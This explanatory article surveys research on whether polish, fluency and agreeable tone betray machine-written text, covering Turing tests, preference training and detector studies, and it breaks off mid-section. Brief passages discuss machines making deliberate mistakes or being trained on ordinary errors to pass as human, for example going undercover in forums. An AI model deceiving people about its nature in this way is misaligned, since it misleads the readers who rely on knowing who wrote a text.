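# Excess polish and idealized quality as signs of machine authorship

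## What does it mean for good writing to give a machine away?

People trying to work out whether a person or a computer program wrote a text often go by its quality, and high quality often makes them suspicious. An essay with no spelling mistakes, a tidy structure, fair treatment of each side and a pleasant tone can make a reader suspect a chatbot (a program that converses in ordinary language). People had this suspicion before any program could write well. Researchers in psychology, philosophy and computer science study whether such polish is a reliable sign of machine text, whether readers rely on it, and how often it leads them to accuse a human writer.

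On 8 November 1991 the Computer Museum in Boston held the first Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges typed messages to hidden partners and tried to tell the people from the programs. Shieber (1994), who was a referee, describes the day in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*. The ten judges had answered a newspaper advertisement and had no special expertise in computer science. There were six programs and, after equipment failures, only two of the planned four people, each with one topic. A judge had about seven minutes with each partner, then ranked all eight from least to most human and marked where they thought the computers ended and the people began.

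One of the two people was Cynthia Clay, a Shakespeare enthusiast whose topic was Shakespeare. Judges classified her as a computer three times. At least one did so on the premise that no human would "have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". The contest's organiser, Robert Epstein, and Seibel (1992), who interviewed Clay for *Turing Test, Etc*, both counted two such judges. Nearly every judge asked for her favourite play, and she named a different one each time to keep herself interested. She warned them that it is bad luck to name "the Scottish play", and said Lady Macbeth sounds sinister because of all the s's in her speeches.

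The programs sounded nothing like Clay. One was supposed to be a seven-year-old girl, and when a judge asked what she was learning in school, it answered, for the second time, that its name was Lori. That judge told Seibel that the programs' two big giveaways were repeated answers and ignored questions. So whoever took Clay for a machine had not learned from the other terminals that machines know a lot. Only a minority of judges made this mistake, and on average the judges ranked both people above all six programs. But Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Human misidentification in Turing tests*, present transcripts from a 2012 event at Bletchley Park in which judges also took hidden people for machines, an error they call the confederate effect.

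### Deliberate mistakes

The contest's form came from the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he proposed an "imitation game", now better known as the Turing test, in which an interrogator questions unseen players by typed message and a machine tries to pass for a person. He considered the objection that machines cannot make mistakes, so an interrogator could simply set some arithmetic and the machine "would be unmasked because of its deadly accuracy". Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes chosen to confuse the interrogator.

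"Computing Machinery and Intelligence" may contain an example of a deliberate mistake. An imaginary interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the player waits about thirty seconds before answering 105621, which is 100 too low. It is unclear whether Turing intended the error. He recognized that not every error would help a machine pass as human, since a mechanical fault would probably lead it to choose an unsuitable kind of mistake. He also saw that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by slow, inaccurate arithmetic.

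Near the end of the paper, Turing describes another route, in which a machine that learns from teaching picks up human fallibility without special coaching, because nothing learned is ever completely certain. He does not reconcile the two passages. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, treats the learning passage as decisive and argues that Turing never had trickery in mind. That is hard to square with the remark about arithmetic, or with a 1952 BBC discussion, quoted by Kabbach (2025) in *Normality and the Turing Test*, in which Turing allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks", including spelling mistakes. By 1991, Loebner Prize entrants were using such tricks in earnest, and Shieber lists random typing errors among the crude tricks that the contest rewarded.

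The idea that a machine would be perfect is older still. In April 1836 Edgar Allan Poe published an unsigned essay in the *Southern Literary Messenger* about the Turk, a chess-playing figure that its exhibitor passed off as an automaton. Poe argued that a pure machine would always win, and the Turk sometimes lost, so there had to be a man inside. He also noticed that it moved at irregular intervals, though a mechanism could easily have kept regular time. There was a man inside, but Poe was wrong to think a machine would always win. Chess programs lost to people for decades.

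### The forms of idealized quality

Clay's learning, Turing's sums and the Turk's losses all concern a standard that people admire but mostly fail to meet. Here, writing has *idealized quality* if it is closer to what readers say they want (clear, correct, balanced, kind) than most people's writing is. This quality comes in several forms, and evidence about one doesn't apply to the others.

Correctness is the easiest to check, because spelling, grammar and sums have right answers. Fluency is how easily the sentences read, and a fluent text can be full of false statements. Balance means treating each side fairly, usually with hedges such as "may" and "in some cases". An agreeable tone is polite, warm and encouraging, and readers differ a good deal in how much of it they can tolerate. Breadth of knowledge made Clay look suspicious. Evenness differs from the other qualities because it concerns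 how much a text varies, not how good it is, so a text that is mediocre throughout is still even. Poe's point about the Turk's timing concerned evenness.

Most of these signs appear in the explanations of a recent detector, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. In *READER*, Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained the detector to write out its reasons before giving a verdict. It cites smooth and unvarying prose, balanced paragraphs, careful hedging, politeness and unnatural completeness as signs of a machine, and uneven texture and imperfection as signs of a person. It classified 95.3% of the test texts correctly, but that figure measures only the accuracy of its verdicts. It learned its reasons from explanations written by another model, GPT-5. The researchers kept an explanation if it had the right format and ended in the right answer, and neither condition guarantees that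 a sign such as politeness distinguishes machine text from human text.

### Cue validity and cue use

People who talk about machine polish tend to run three claims together:

- machine text differs from human text in quality;
- judges use that difference when they decide who wrote something;
- judges who use it are right more often.

In 1991 the programs were dreadful compared with the people, yet at least one judge took excellence as the mark of a machine and mistook Clay for one.

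Psychologists distinguish such things using terms from a model of judgement that Egon Brunswik published in 1956. In the model, a judge cannot see the fact in question and has to infer it from imperfect signs, or cues. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), which applies the model to artificial survey respondents, separates how strongly a cue relates to the hidden fact from how much weight the judge gives it. For authorship, a *cue* is any feature of a text that a reader or program might take as a sign of who wrote it. *Cue validity* is how well the cue actually separates machine text from human text. *Cue use* is how strongly judges rely on the cue, and in which direction.

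Direction matters more than one might expect. Take an invented case with 100 machine texts and 100 human texts, where 80 of the machine texts and 30 of the human ones have flawless spelling. The cue is valid. Here is how three judges fare with it:

| What the judge does | Machine texts judged correctly | Human texts judged correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Calls flawless texts machine-written | 80 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 75% |
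| Ignores spelling and tosses a coin | about 50 of 100 | about 50 of 100 | about 50% |
| Calls flawless texts human | 20 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 25% |

*Chance accuracy* is the score expected from guessing, which is 50% here. The last judge scores far below that, which is possible only because the judge has noticed a real difference but misinterpreted it. This judge would do as well as the first by reversing every answer.

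When half the texts come from each source, a bias toward one answer can't by itself push a judge's accuracy below 50%, because even a judge who says "human" every time is right half the time. With nine machine texts for every human one, the same judge scores 10%, so a low percentage means little without knowing the mix of texts.

The first judge in the table also labels 30 of the 100 human texts "machine" because their spelling is flawless, so its *false-positive rate* is 30%. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of a cue as evidence by how many times more probable the cue is in a machine's text than in a person's. For flawless spelling, it is 80% divided by 30%, or about 2.7. A ratio of 1 would make the cue worthless as evidence, and a ratio below 1 would point towards a person.

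How far to trust a suspicion then depends on how common machine texts were to begin with. If one text in ten comes from a machine, the odds start at 1 to 9, and the cue multiplies them by 2.7. The probability that a flawless text is machine-written is then about 23%, so people wrote most of the flawless texts.

Clay's judge went wrong at this step. Hardly anyone knows as much about Shakespeare as she did, but the ratio also depends on how often a machine would show that knowledge. In 1991 none of the six programs came close, so her knowledge was strong evidence that she was human.

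### What a language model does

Today's chatbots run on *language models*. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each possible next token a probability based on the preceding text. After "once upon a", the word "time" has a very high probability. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The same probabilities can be used to score an existing text for *typicality*, which is how predictable its words are to the model. Conventional, fluent prose scores high.

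A *base model* is trained only to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of existing writing. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. The model usually learns first to imitate example dialogues, then to produce the sort of answer that human or AI raters prefer. Much of the polish comes from post-training.

A model that writes like a machine can still be bad at identifying machine text. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, gave four commercial models short German chat messages, some written by students and some by two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. However he worded the question, no model labelled more than 16% of the machine messages as AI. That could be a bias toward answering "human", so he also looked at how confident each model's answers were. Given a random pair of one machine message and one human message, Claude Opus 4.6 rated the machine message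 closer to "AI" 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt. It could often tell the two apart, but its threshold for answering "AI" was far too high. The small GPT-5.4-mini rated the machine message closer to "AI" only 20% to 34% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

Laubrock explains that a reluctance to say "AI" cannot account for that last result, because it would shift the threshold for all texts equally without changing their ranking. A score below 50% on this measure, like the third judge's in the table, means that the ranking itself is reversed. The messages did contain usable cues, since human participants in a separate experiment ranked them correctly about 82% of the time. Laubrock's main experiments, on six models whose internal workings can be inspected, found a similar pattern. Simple word statistics separated human from machine texts well, but the models' own answers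 did not and often ranked them in reverse.

### Is the Turing test a test of being ordinary?

Kabbach offers a reason to expect polish to be a valid sign of machine authorship. He argues that the Turing test targets normal intelligence, the error-prone kind most people have, and cites a remark attributed to Turing in 1943: "All I'm after is just a *mediocre* brain". Developers of commercial language models instead want correct answers and perfect spelling, because their customers do. Kabbach calls the result "artificial smartness" and thinks a system built to be exceptional will tend to fail a test of being normal. In his account, a machine is at first too bad to seem normal, then good enough for a while, and eventually too good if its developers keep improving it.

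Spelling is his main example. He reports that perfect spelling often helped judges pick out the machines in practical Turing tests at Reading in 2008 and Bletchley Park in 2012. He also cites a count in which only 10.7% of TOEFL and GRE essays by native English speakers had no spelling mistakes. If every machine essay were spotless, the likelihood ratio would be a little over nine, making perfect spelling a good cue. But those writers were sitting an examination, and spotless text is surely much more common among people with a spell-checker and time to use it, so the ratio for them would be lower.

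A judge who tests for normality will repeatedly misjudge people like Clay, who was human but knew far more about Shakespeare than the average person. Kabbach more or less accepts this, because on his reading the test was never a test of humanity. But it is a serious defect for anyone who wants to know who wrote an essay, because the best writers are the most exposed to suspicion.

Kabbach's prediction that chatbots are unlikely to pass has held up poorly. Gonçalves, writing in the same year, says that language models now pass. Kabbach has two replies to such results. One is that a model that passes may be in the middle zone only temporarily. The other is that normal and correct behaviour often coincide, and in those cases a machine trained to be correct looks normal. The second reply seems better, but it limits the theory to cases where ordinary people fall well short of the ideal.

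Kabbach grants that a language model could be trained on text with mistakes in it, and that ordinary behaviour might be the better target for a chatbot meant to go undercover in an online forum. The models are too good because of what people use them for. But the mistakes would have to be the ones ordinary people make, not random typos, as Turing's remark about the badly chosen error implied. Someone would have to find out what the normal mistakes are, in spelling and in everything else, and then build the training data around them. Kabbach regards that as a large scientific project, and the one Turing had in mind.

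## Why do chatbots write more smoothly and agreeably than people?

Much of a chatbot's polish comes from post-training, which makes the model answer like an assistant. Before post-training, a base model has learned from rants, typos and half-finished forum posts as well as from edited books, and it can continue any of them in the same style. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add three more questions, because lists of questions also occur in its training text.

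The first stage, imitating example answers from people or other models, is called *supervised fine-tuning*. The next stage works from comparisons. Raters read two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and developers train a reward model to predict those choices. The reward model gives each answer a number, its reward. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns two rewards into a probability:

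P(raters prefer A to B) = exp(reward of A) / (exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B))

Only the difference between the rewards matters. Equal rewards give 50%, an advantage of one unit gives about 73%, and an advantage of two units gives about 88%.

Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn more reward. They also subtract a penalty for drifting from the model they started with, since a model that chases reward alone can end up producing strange text that happens to score well. The penalty is a number β (beta) multiplied by a standard measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. If the starting point is the base model, the best possible trade between reward and penalty has an exact form:

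new probability = base probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1. Real training only approximates this solution. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the model toward the same solution using the raters' choices, without a separate reward model.

Suppose the base model gives a polished answer with probability 0.2 and a plain one with probability 0.8, and the polished answer earns one more unit of reward. With β at 0.5, exp(1/0.5) is about 7.4, which raises the polished answer's weight from 0.2 to 1.48 while the plain one stays at 0.8. Dividing by the total gives the polished answer a probability of about 0.65. With β at 0.25, the multiplier is about 55 and the probability is about 0.93. By the Bradley-Terry formula, only 73% of raters would prefer the polished answer, so at this setting the model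 gives it more often than raters would choose it.

Quality, as the raters judge it, has gone up. With only two possible answers, variety falls only at the lower β, since a split of 65 to 35 is more even than 20 to 80. But there are usually many ways to write a plain answer. If the plain 0.8 consists of eight different answers with a probability of 0.1 each, variety falls from the start. The last column of this table measures variety as the number of equally likely answers that would be just as hard to guess between.

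| Model | Polished answer | Each plain answer | Effective number of answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base | 20% | 10% | 8.7 |
| Trained, β = 0.5 | 65% | 4.4% | 4.0 |
| Trained, β = 0.25 | 93% | 0.9% | 1.5 |

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studied Olmo 3, a model family with public versions from each stage of training. A judge model preferred the finished assistants' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. But the effective number of different stories in 16 attempts fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for the assistants.

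### Raters like familiar wording

Raters are supposed to reward good answers, but they may also reward answers that merely sound familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested this on HelpSteer, a public collection of answers with ratings for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They picked out 6,874 pairs in which both answers had the same correctness rating. Even so, the answer that a base model found more predictable tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They call this *typicality bias* and write it into the reward:

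reward = true usefulness + α × log(base probability) + noise

If raters didn't care about typicality, α would be zero. The estimates were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. The explanation is psychological. People tend to like what is familiar, and they judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. The more predictable answer may also have been clearer, and preferring clarity isn't a bias. So α probably reflects both a taste for the familiar and some reasonable judgement.

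Putting this reward into the formula for the trained model has the effect of raising the base probability to a power, γ = 1 + α/β. Take two equally good jokes, one of them twice as probable as the other under the base model. If γ is 2, the first becomes four times as probable, and if γ is 3, eight times. (The estimate of 0.57 can't go straight into γ, because Zhang and colleagues fitted it to the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the whole text.)

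Typical text can be better than most people's writing, as spelling shows. A writer who misspells 2% of words, always in the same way for a given word, would produce an error-free 300-word essay about once in 430 attempts. The error-free version is still the most probable single version, because each misspelling is rarer than the correct spelling. With γ at 2, the error rate falls from 2% to about 0.04%, and nearly nine essays in ten are error-free. Favouring the most predictable choice at each word is enough to cause this improvement, even if nobody rewards good spelling.

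Readers don't necessarily take smoothness as a sign of machine authorship. Participants in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) found the machine texts easier to read, but tended to assume the more readable text in a pair was human-written.

Raters' tastes also show up in word choice. ChatGPT became known for overusing "delve", "meticulous" and "intricacies". *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) identified words that the assistant version of Meta's Llama uses much more than the base version. In an experiment, people preferred texts with many of those words to texts with few. A review, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), concludes that neither the training data nor the design of the models explains the overuse, and that human feedback is a better explanation. It isn't clear why raters like these words. The raters may come from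 places where the words are more common, or the rating task itself may be responsible. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters in a hurry may judge by superficial features, in which case a model could learn tastes that the same people wouldn't endorse if they had more time.

There is less evidence on agreeable tone. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model's top-scoring tokens included "love", "felicity", "wonder", "hope" and "joy". Those are sensible answers to that question, so they don't prove a general preference for warmth. The reward models also made finer distinctions among positive words than among negative ones, but a negatively worded prompt reversed this.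 Christian and colleagues also found that the reward models overvalued frequent words, which fits a preference for the familiar. Scores differed considerably between models, so conclusions about what raters prefer depend partly on which reward model is used.

### Using preference as a detector

If training pushes assistants towards high reward, a reward model might score their text higher than human text and could then be used to detect it. *ReMoDetect* (Lee, Tack and Shin, 2024) tested this with a reward model that had not been trained for detection. The model scored a story by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, above one by a person in 92.8% of random pairs. The average across stories, news and biomedical writing was 79.0%. The gap between human and machine scores was smaller for biomedical writing, where the human texts were by experts.

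Lee and colleagues then trained the reward model further, on pairs of texts, to score the machine's text higher, and the average rose to 97.9%. This made the model a better detector, but the new result is weaker evidence about human preference because the model had been trained to score machine text higher whether or not a human rater would prefer it.

Later results show that much depends on the choice of reward model. In *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested several reward models on text from four older chatbots. They also tried a method that needs no reward model and instead compares how probable a text is under an assistant with how probable it is under the base model that the assistant came from.

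| Score | How often machine text scored above human text |
|---|---:|
| Assistant-to-base ratio, Llama 3.2 1B | 97.2% |
| ReMoDetect, with its extra training | 90.4% |
| Assistant-to-base ratio, Gemma 2 2B | 86.6% |
| Untuned reward model, DeBERTa | 70.4% |
| Untuned reward model, Gemma 2 2B | 50.6% |
| Untuned reward model, Llama 3.2 3B | 46.2% |

Two of the untuned reward models did no better than guessing, and one of those slightly favored the human texts. So reward models don't always score assistants' texts above people's. Liu and colleagues suggest that reward models built to choose between answers may be poorly suited to detection.

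Their ratio follows from the formula for the trained model. Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

reward = β × log(new probability / base probability) + β × log Z

Z depends on the prompt but not on the answer. Liu and colleagues leave the prompt empty, so the last term is the same for every text and can't affect the ranking. Neither can multiplying by β. That leaves the logarithm of the ratio of the assistant's probability to the base model's, which they add up token by token. One can therefore recover the reward by looking at what training made more probable.

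The earlier example shows this. At β = 0.5, the probability of the polished answer rose from 0.2 to 0.65, a ratio of about 3.2, and that of the plain answer fell from 0.8 to 0.35, a ratio of about 0.44. The logarithms of these ratios, 1.18 and −0.82, differ by 2. Multiplying this difference by β gives 1, the difference in reward between the two answers.

If the base model wrote exactly as people do, this would also be the likelihood ratio for authorship. The polished answer would be 3.2 times as probable from the assistant as from a person, and whatever raters reward most would be the best evidence of a machine. But polish that is common among people can only be weak evidence. People already give the polished answer a fifth of the time, and no probability can exceed 1, so the ratio can't exceed 5 however much developers train the model.

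The derivation assumes that training reached its optimum and that only reward drove it. Actual assistants have also had supervised fine-tuning, so the ratio reflects everything that post-training changed, including habits that no rater asked for. The ratio's success shows that post-training leaves recognisable traces, but not that raters' preferences account for all of them.

The method also did slightly worse on reviews than on scientific papers, ranking 97.0% of pairs correctly against 98.6%. Liu and colleagues guess that favourable reviews caused the drop, because their benign tone gets a high reward whoever wrote them. The method did worse still when people used a language model to polish their own writing, ranking only 85.4% of pairs correctly.

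### The same text from a person, a base model and an assistant

Having a base model and its assistant version write the same piece shows more directly what post-training adds. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, used the openings of human-written essays, news articles, scientific abstracts, short stories and opinion pieces. A base model continued each opening, and the assistant wrote a piece on the same topic with the same first words. The researchers kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original, so that length couldn't reveal the source of a text.

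Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 98.5% of the assistants' texts and only 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. The researchers had already filtered out the repetition and nonsense that base models sometimes produce. Since machines wrote both kinds of text, the detectors can't be responding to machine authorship alone.

A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the assistants' texts more fluent than the base models' texts about 94% of the time. One of the researchers, rating a small sample blind, also favored the assistants' texts overall. Within machine text, the more fluent version was therefore far easier to detect. The fluency comparison left out the human originals, so it doesn't show whether the assistants wrote more fluently than the people did.

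The two models had received different kinds of prompt, which could explain part of the gap. Anand and colleagues therefore repeated the test on three pairs of models with identical prompts, and detection rates for the assistants were still between 31 and 90 percentage points higher. It is harder to rule out that base-model text escaped detection simply because it was unfamiliar to a detector trained mainly on chatbot output. In that case, a low detection rate would be weak evidence that the text was humanlike.

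The study's second measure doesn't depend on detectors. For every word in a text, the researchers found the longest run of words starting there that also appears in a huge collection of writing, nearly all of it from before ChatGPT. The average length of these runs is the text's *overlap density*.

| Kind of text | Human | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.2 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
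| News articles | 11.7 | 7.8 | 5.3 |
| College essays | 10.7 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Short stories | 10.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 |

The assistants were furthest from human writing in every row. The drop from human to base model was also larger than the drop from base model to assistant in every row, but this may not mean that post-training is the smaller cause, because the human scores are probably too high. The collection includes the sources of some of these texts, so a human essay could match a copy of itself. The comparison between base model and assistant is more reliable, and it shows only a modest difference for essays and opinion pieces.

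Anand and colleagues also suppressed part of what post-training had changed inside the assistants. For most models, Pangram then flagged far fewer texts, though the texts were somewhat less fluent.

### Does the polish come from edited training text?

A rival explanation is that models write smoothly because they learned from smooth writing. Editors and proofreaders have revised much of the text in books and newspapers, and a model trained on it might write polished prose before any rater sees its answers.

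Base models mostly don't sound like assistants, which suggests that pretraining alone doesn't explain why chatbots write so smoothly and agreeably. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared models with human writers across many genres and found that a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human range of styles. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which covers English and Czech, reports that base models generally did better on this benchmark than models trained to follow instructions.

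*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. It examined 13 models, including base models, and found that every one differed from human style on at least 15 of 24 features. All of them began more sentences with "However" than people do. The study counts a feature as different when a model's rate is more than 10% away from the human rate, so a slight excess of one word counts as much as a large excess of headings. The results still show that base models aren't a perfect stand-in for people.

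Some habits are stronger before post-training than after it. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared essays on ten topics by a base version of Llama 3.1 and its assistant version. The base model produced 28 formatting marks of the kind used for headings and lists, and the assistant produced only 5. The base model used four em dashes in about 8,000 words, and the assistant used none. Four dashes are too few to prove much, but the formatting marks must have come from the original training text, and post-training removed most of them.

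The better version of the rival explanation is that the polish comes from the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning. These are clean, complete and polite, so a model that imitates them will be polished before any reward-based training. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two model families through training and measured how predictable their short stories were to a base model from the other family. After supervised fine-tuning, the stories were 9.2% less surprising per token in one family and 24.9% less in the other. Preference training didn't make them any more predictable and, if anything, made them slightly less so. The stories kept getting more predictable only when they were scored by an assistant from the same family.

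Other studies disagree about which stage of training reduces variety. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), earlier work found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training destroyed it. Karouzos and colleagues' results may explain the disagreement, because the two Olmo 3 assistants they studied lost different amounts of variety at each stage. One learned from examples written by only two other models, and it lost 62% of the base model's variety during supervised fine-tuning and another 4 points during preference training. The other learned from a broader set of examples and lost 38% during fine-tuning and another 23 points during preference training. Both went through the stages in the same order, so the examples probably made the difference.

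This means raters' comparisons can't be the whole explanation, but raters may still matter indirectly. The examples for Olmo 3 came largely from other assistants, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. A model that imitates an assistant can pick up the preferences of the raters who helped train that assistant. Lee and colleagues suggest something similar about an earlier Olmo model that had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. Their tuned detector still ranked the model's texts above human ones in 94% to 99% of pairs, and they think the example answers had already taught the model what people prefer.

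Developers increasingly use models as raters too, which might strengthen the preference for predictable text with each generation. Nik Khah and Bahreini asked models which of two stories was better and found that post-training hardly changed how often they chose the more predictable one. The data rule out a shift of much more than 5 percentage points. The models they tested were small, with 7 billion parameters, so larger ones could differ.

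Karouzos and colleagues also tested models trained without the examples or the preference comparisons. Starting from the base model, these were trained directly on rewards for tasks such as mathematics and programming. On average they kept 93% of the base model's variety, and their stories were no better than the base model's, winning about half of the comparisons. This suggests that training on rewards produces polish only when the rewards, or the examples that come before them, favour polished writing.

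## What do readers notice in essays, articles and reviews?

Most people do little better than chance at telling whether a person or a program wrote a short text, but they have theories about how to tell, and they share some of them. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) ran six experiments in which 4,600 people read self-descriptions of the kind found on dating sites, in job applications and on Airbnb host pages. Some came from real profiles, and language models from around the time of GPT-3 wrote the rest.

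In the three main experiments, accuracy was between 50% and 52%. Paying participants for correct answers didn't improve it, and neither did telling them after each guess whether they were right. But participants agreed with one another slightly more often than they would have by chance, so some must have been relying on the same cues.

When the researchers asked for reasons, 40% of the answers mentioned content. Many readers thought that details about family and life experience suggested a human author. Grammar came up in 28%, with some readers taking mistakes as a sign of a bad program and others as a sign of a fallible human.

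People are often wrong about their own reasons, so Jakesch and colleagues also examined the texts themselves. They had 1,300 other people mark descriptions that seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, and checked how each feature related to the guesses in the main experiments.

| Feature | Ratings of machine texts that reported it | Ratings of human texts that reported it | Guesses it pushed readers towards |
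|---|---:|---:|---|
| Nonsensical content | 13.6% | 9.6% | Machine |
| Repetition | 12.7% | 7.1% | Machine |
| Grammatical problems | 14.8% | 19.6% | Machine |

Readers were right to treat nonsense and repetition as signs of a machine. They also suspected a machine when they saw bad grammar, long words or unusual word pairs, but these were more common in the human texts. First-person pronouns and family topics made readers think a person had written the text, but machine texts contained them about as often.

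Correct grammar was a valid but barely useful cue to machine authorship here. Raters reported no grammatical problems in about 85% of their ratings of machine texts and 80% of their ratings of human texts, a likelihood ratio of 1.06. Nonsense and repetition were more useful cues. A rule that classified a text as machine-written whenever at least a third of its raters found it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time.

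Readers are also easy to fool because they share theories about what human writing looks like. Jakesch and colleagues trained programs to predict which descriptions readers would take for human writing, and used the predictions to select machine texts. Readers judged 65.7% of the selected texts to be human, compared with 51.7% of the texts people had written.

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), a more recent study of news, reaches a similar conclusion on weaker evidence. Across 2,318 judgments, it found no significant difference between readers' ratings of human-written items and items from six models, including GPT-4o. But about 98% of the items were machine-written, which would leave fewer than 50 judgments of human writing if readers saw the two kinds in proportion. The reported counts are also inconsistent, since 1,054 participants judging at least five items each would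 have made more than 5,000 judgments. People who said they knew a lot about fake news were more accurate, but with so few human items, readers who were merely more suspicious would also look more accurate.

### Readers who write with chatbots

Some readers are very good at recognizing machine-written articles. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested people on 300 nonfiction articles. Half came from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*. A model wrote the other half, each from the title and subtitle of a published article and at about the same length. Readers gave a verdict, a confidence rating and a paragraph of explanation, and received no feedback on whether their verdicts were right.

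Four readers who rarely or never used chatbots for writing flagged 57% of the machine articles in the first batch as machine-written, and about 52% of the human ones. Five readers who often used chatbots for writing and editing flagged 93% of the machine articles and 3% of the human ones. Over all 300 articles, the majority verdict of those five was wrong once, on a piece by OpenAI's o1-Pro about a possible undiscovered planet.

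These five were unusual even among frequent users. One came from a pilot study. Russell and colleagues then recruited ten more people who had worked as writers or editors and often used chatbots, and kept the four who passed two tests. The second test was the first batch of 60 articles, so the four had to score well on it to take part. The remaining 240 articles are a fairer measure of the group's accuracy, and the majority verdict was right on 239 of them.

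Voting helped because the five experts looked for different things. Individually, they made more mistakes. On average, each caught 87% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the human ones, and one expert flagged 30% of the human articles in one batch. Another, who took contractions and slang as signs of human writing, caught only 17% of o1-Pro's ordinary articles and none of those it wrote after the researchers gave it a list of machine habits to avoid.

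Russell and colleagues sorted the experts' explanations by the cues they mentioned, using GPT-4o for most of the work. The percentages below include explanations for wrong verdicts and explanations of why a text seemed human. An explanation could mention several cues. The labels in the last column are a rough division and not the researchers' own.

| Cue | Explanations mentioning it | What experts expected from a machine | Type |
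|---|---:|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Overused words such as "crucial" and "testament" | Habit |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | Predictable patterns, lists of exactly three | Habit |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | Hardly any mistakes | Polish |
| Originality | 23.7% | Safe writing without surprises or humour | Fault |
| Quotations | 22.3% | Speakers who all sound alike | Fault |
| Clarity | 19.5% | Too much explanation, irrelevant detail | Fault |
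| Formatting | 15.0% | Very consistent headings and lists | Polish |
| Conclusions | 13.1% | A neat ending, but repetitive and vaguely hopeful | Both |
| Formality | 12.3% | Few contractions, little slang | Polish |
| Names and titles | 11.7% | The same few names in article after article | Habit |
| Tone | 9.3% | Always neutral or positive | Polish |
| Introductions | 7.3% | Generic scene-setting | Fault |
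| Factual accuracy | 7.2% | Invented or inconsistent facts | Fault |

Habits were the most common clue. Models overuse the word "crucial", for example, though there is nothing especially good or bad about the word itself. Names best show how a cue can be a very reliable sign of machine authorship without having anything to do with quality. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of those by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only one of the five experts noticed.

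The inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word, not just the particular words that experts associated with machines. They also attributed anything in a neutral tone to machines, which led them to misjudge many human writers. They expected people to write more correctly than machines do, while the experts knew that people make more grammatical mistakes. Vocabulary could still mislead the experts, who cited it in 31% of their explanations for wrongly flagging a human article, typically because the writer had used a word such as "delve".

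Polish might have mattered more if the human articles had been worse, but professional writers and copy-editors had worked on them, so a machine had little room to be more correct. High quality is no evidence of a machine when the human writers are this good, and the same is true of research abstracts. *LLM or Human?* (2026) used an automatic measure of grammar, fluency and coherence, which gave the highest scores to abstracts written by people, slightly lower scores to those rewritten by a model, and the lowest to those written entirely by a model.

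It's unclear how far the experts' skill extends beyond articles. One of them also judged amateur stories from Reddit, and Russell and colleagues list that reader's false-positive rate as 93%. They list nearly as high rates for inexperienced readers, yet describe stories as the easier task for them. These figures may therefore be the shares of human stories that readers judged correctly.

The skill may also fade as models change. The experts were already a little less confident about articles by o1-Pro, the newest model in the test, released in December 2024, than about GPT-4o's, averaging 4.21 out of 5 instead of 4.39. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) reports a small test from June 2026 in which readers guessed which version of a literary text was a machine translation. They made 17 correct guesses and 13 wrong ones. Readers who mentioned literal wording or clumsy sentences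 were more often right. Voice and emotional tone came up in two correct guesses and in five wrong ones, where readers found the human translation "flat" and "mechanical". Popular theories, such as the one about em dashes, came up in five correct guesses and five wrong ones. Thirty guesses can't establish much, but faults were again a better guide than impressions of literary quality.

### Do high grades give a machine's essay away?

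Teachers have a different sort of expertise, since they know what their students' work usually looks like. For *Evaluating AI and Human Authorship Quality in Academic Writing through Physics Essays*, Yeadon, Agra and colleagues (2024) gave five markers 60 submissions from a Durham University course on the history and philosophy of physics. Each submission contained five short essays. Students had written half the submissions before ChatGPT appeared, and GPT-4 wrote the other half. The markers graded all the submissions before guessing who had written them.

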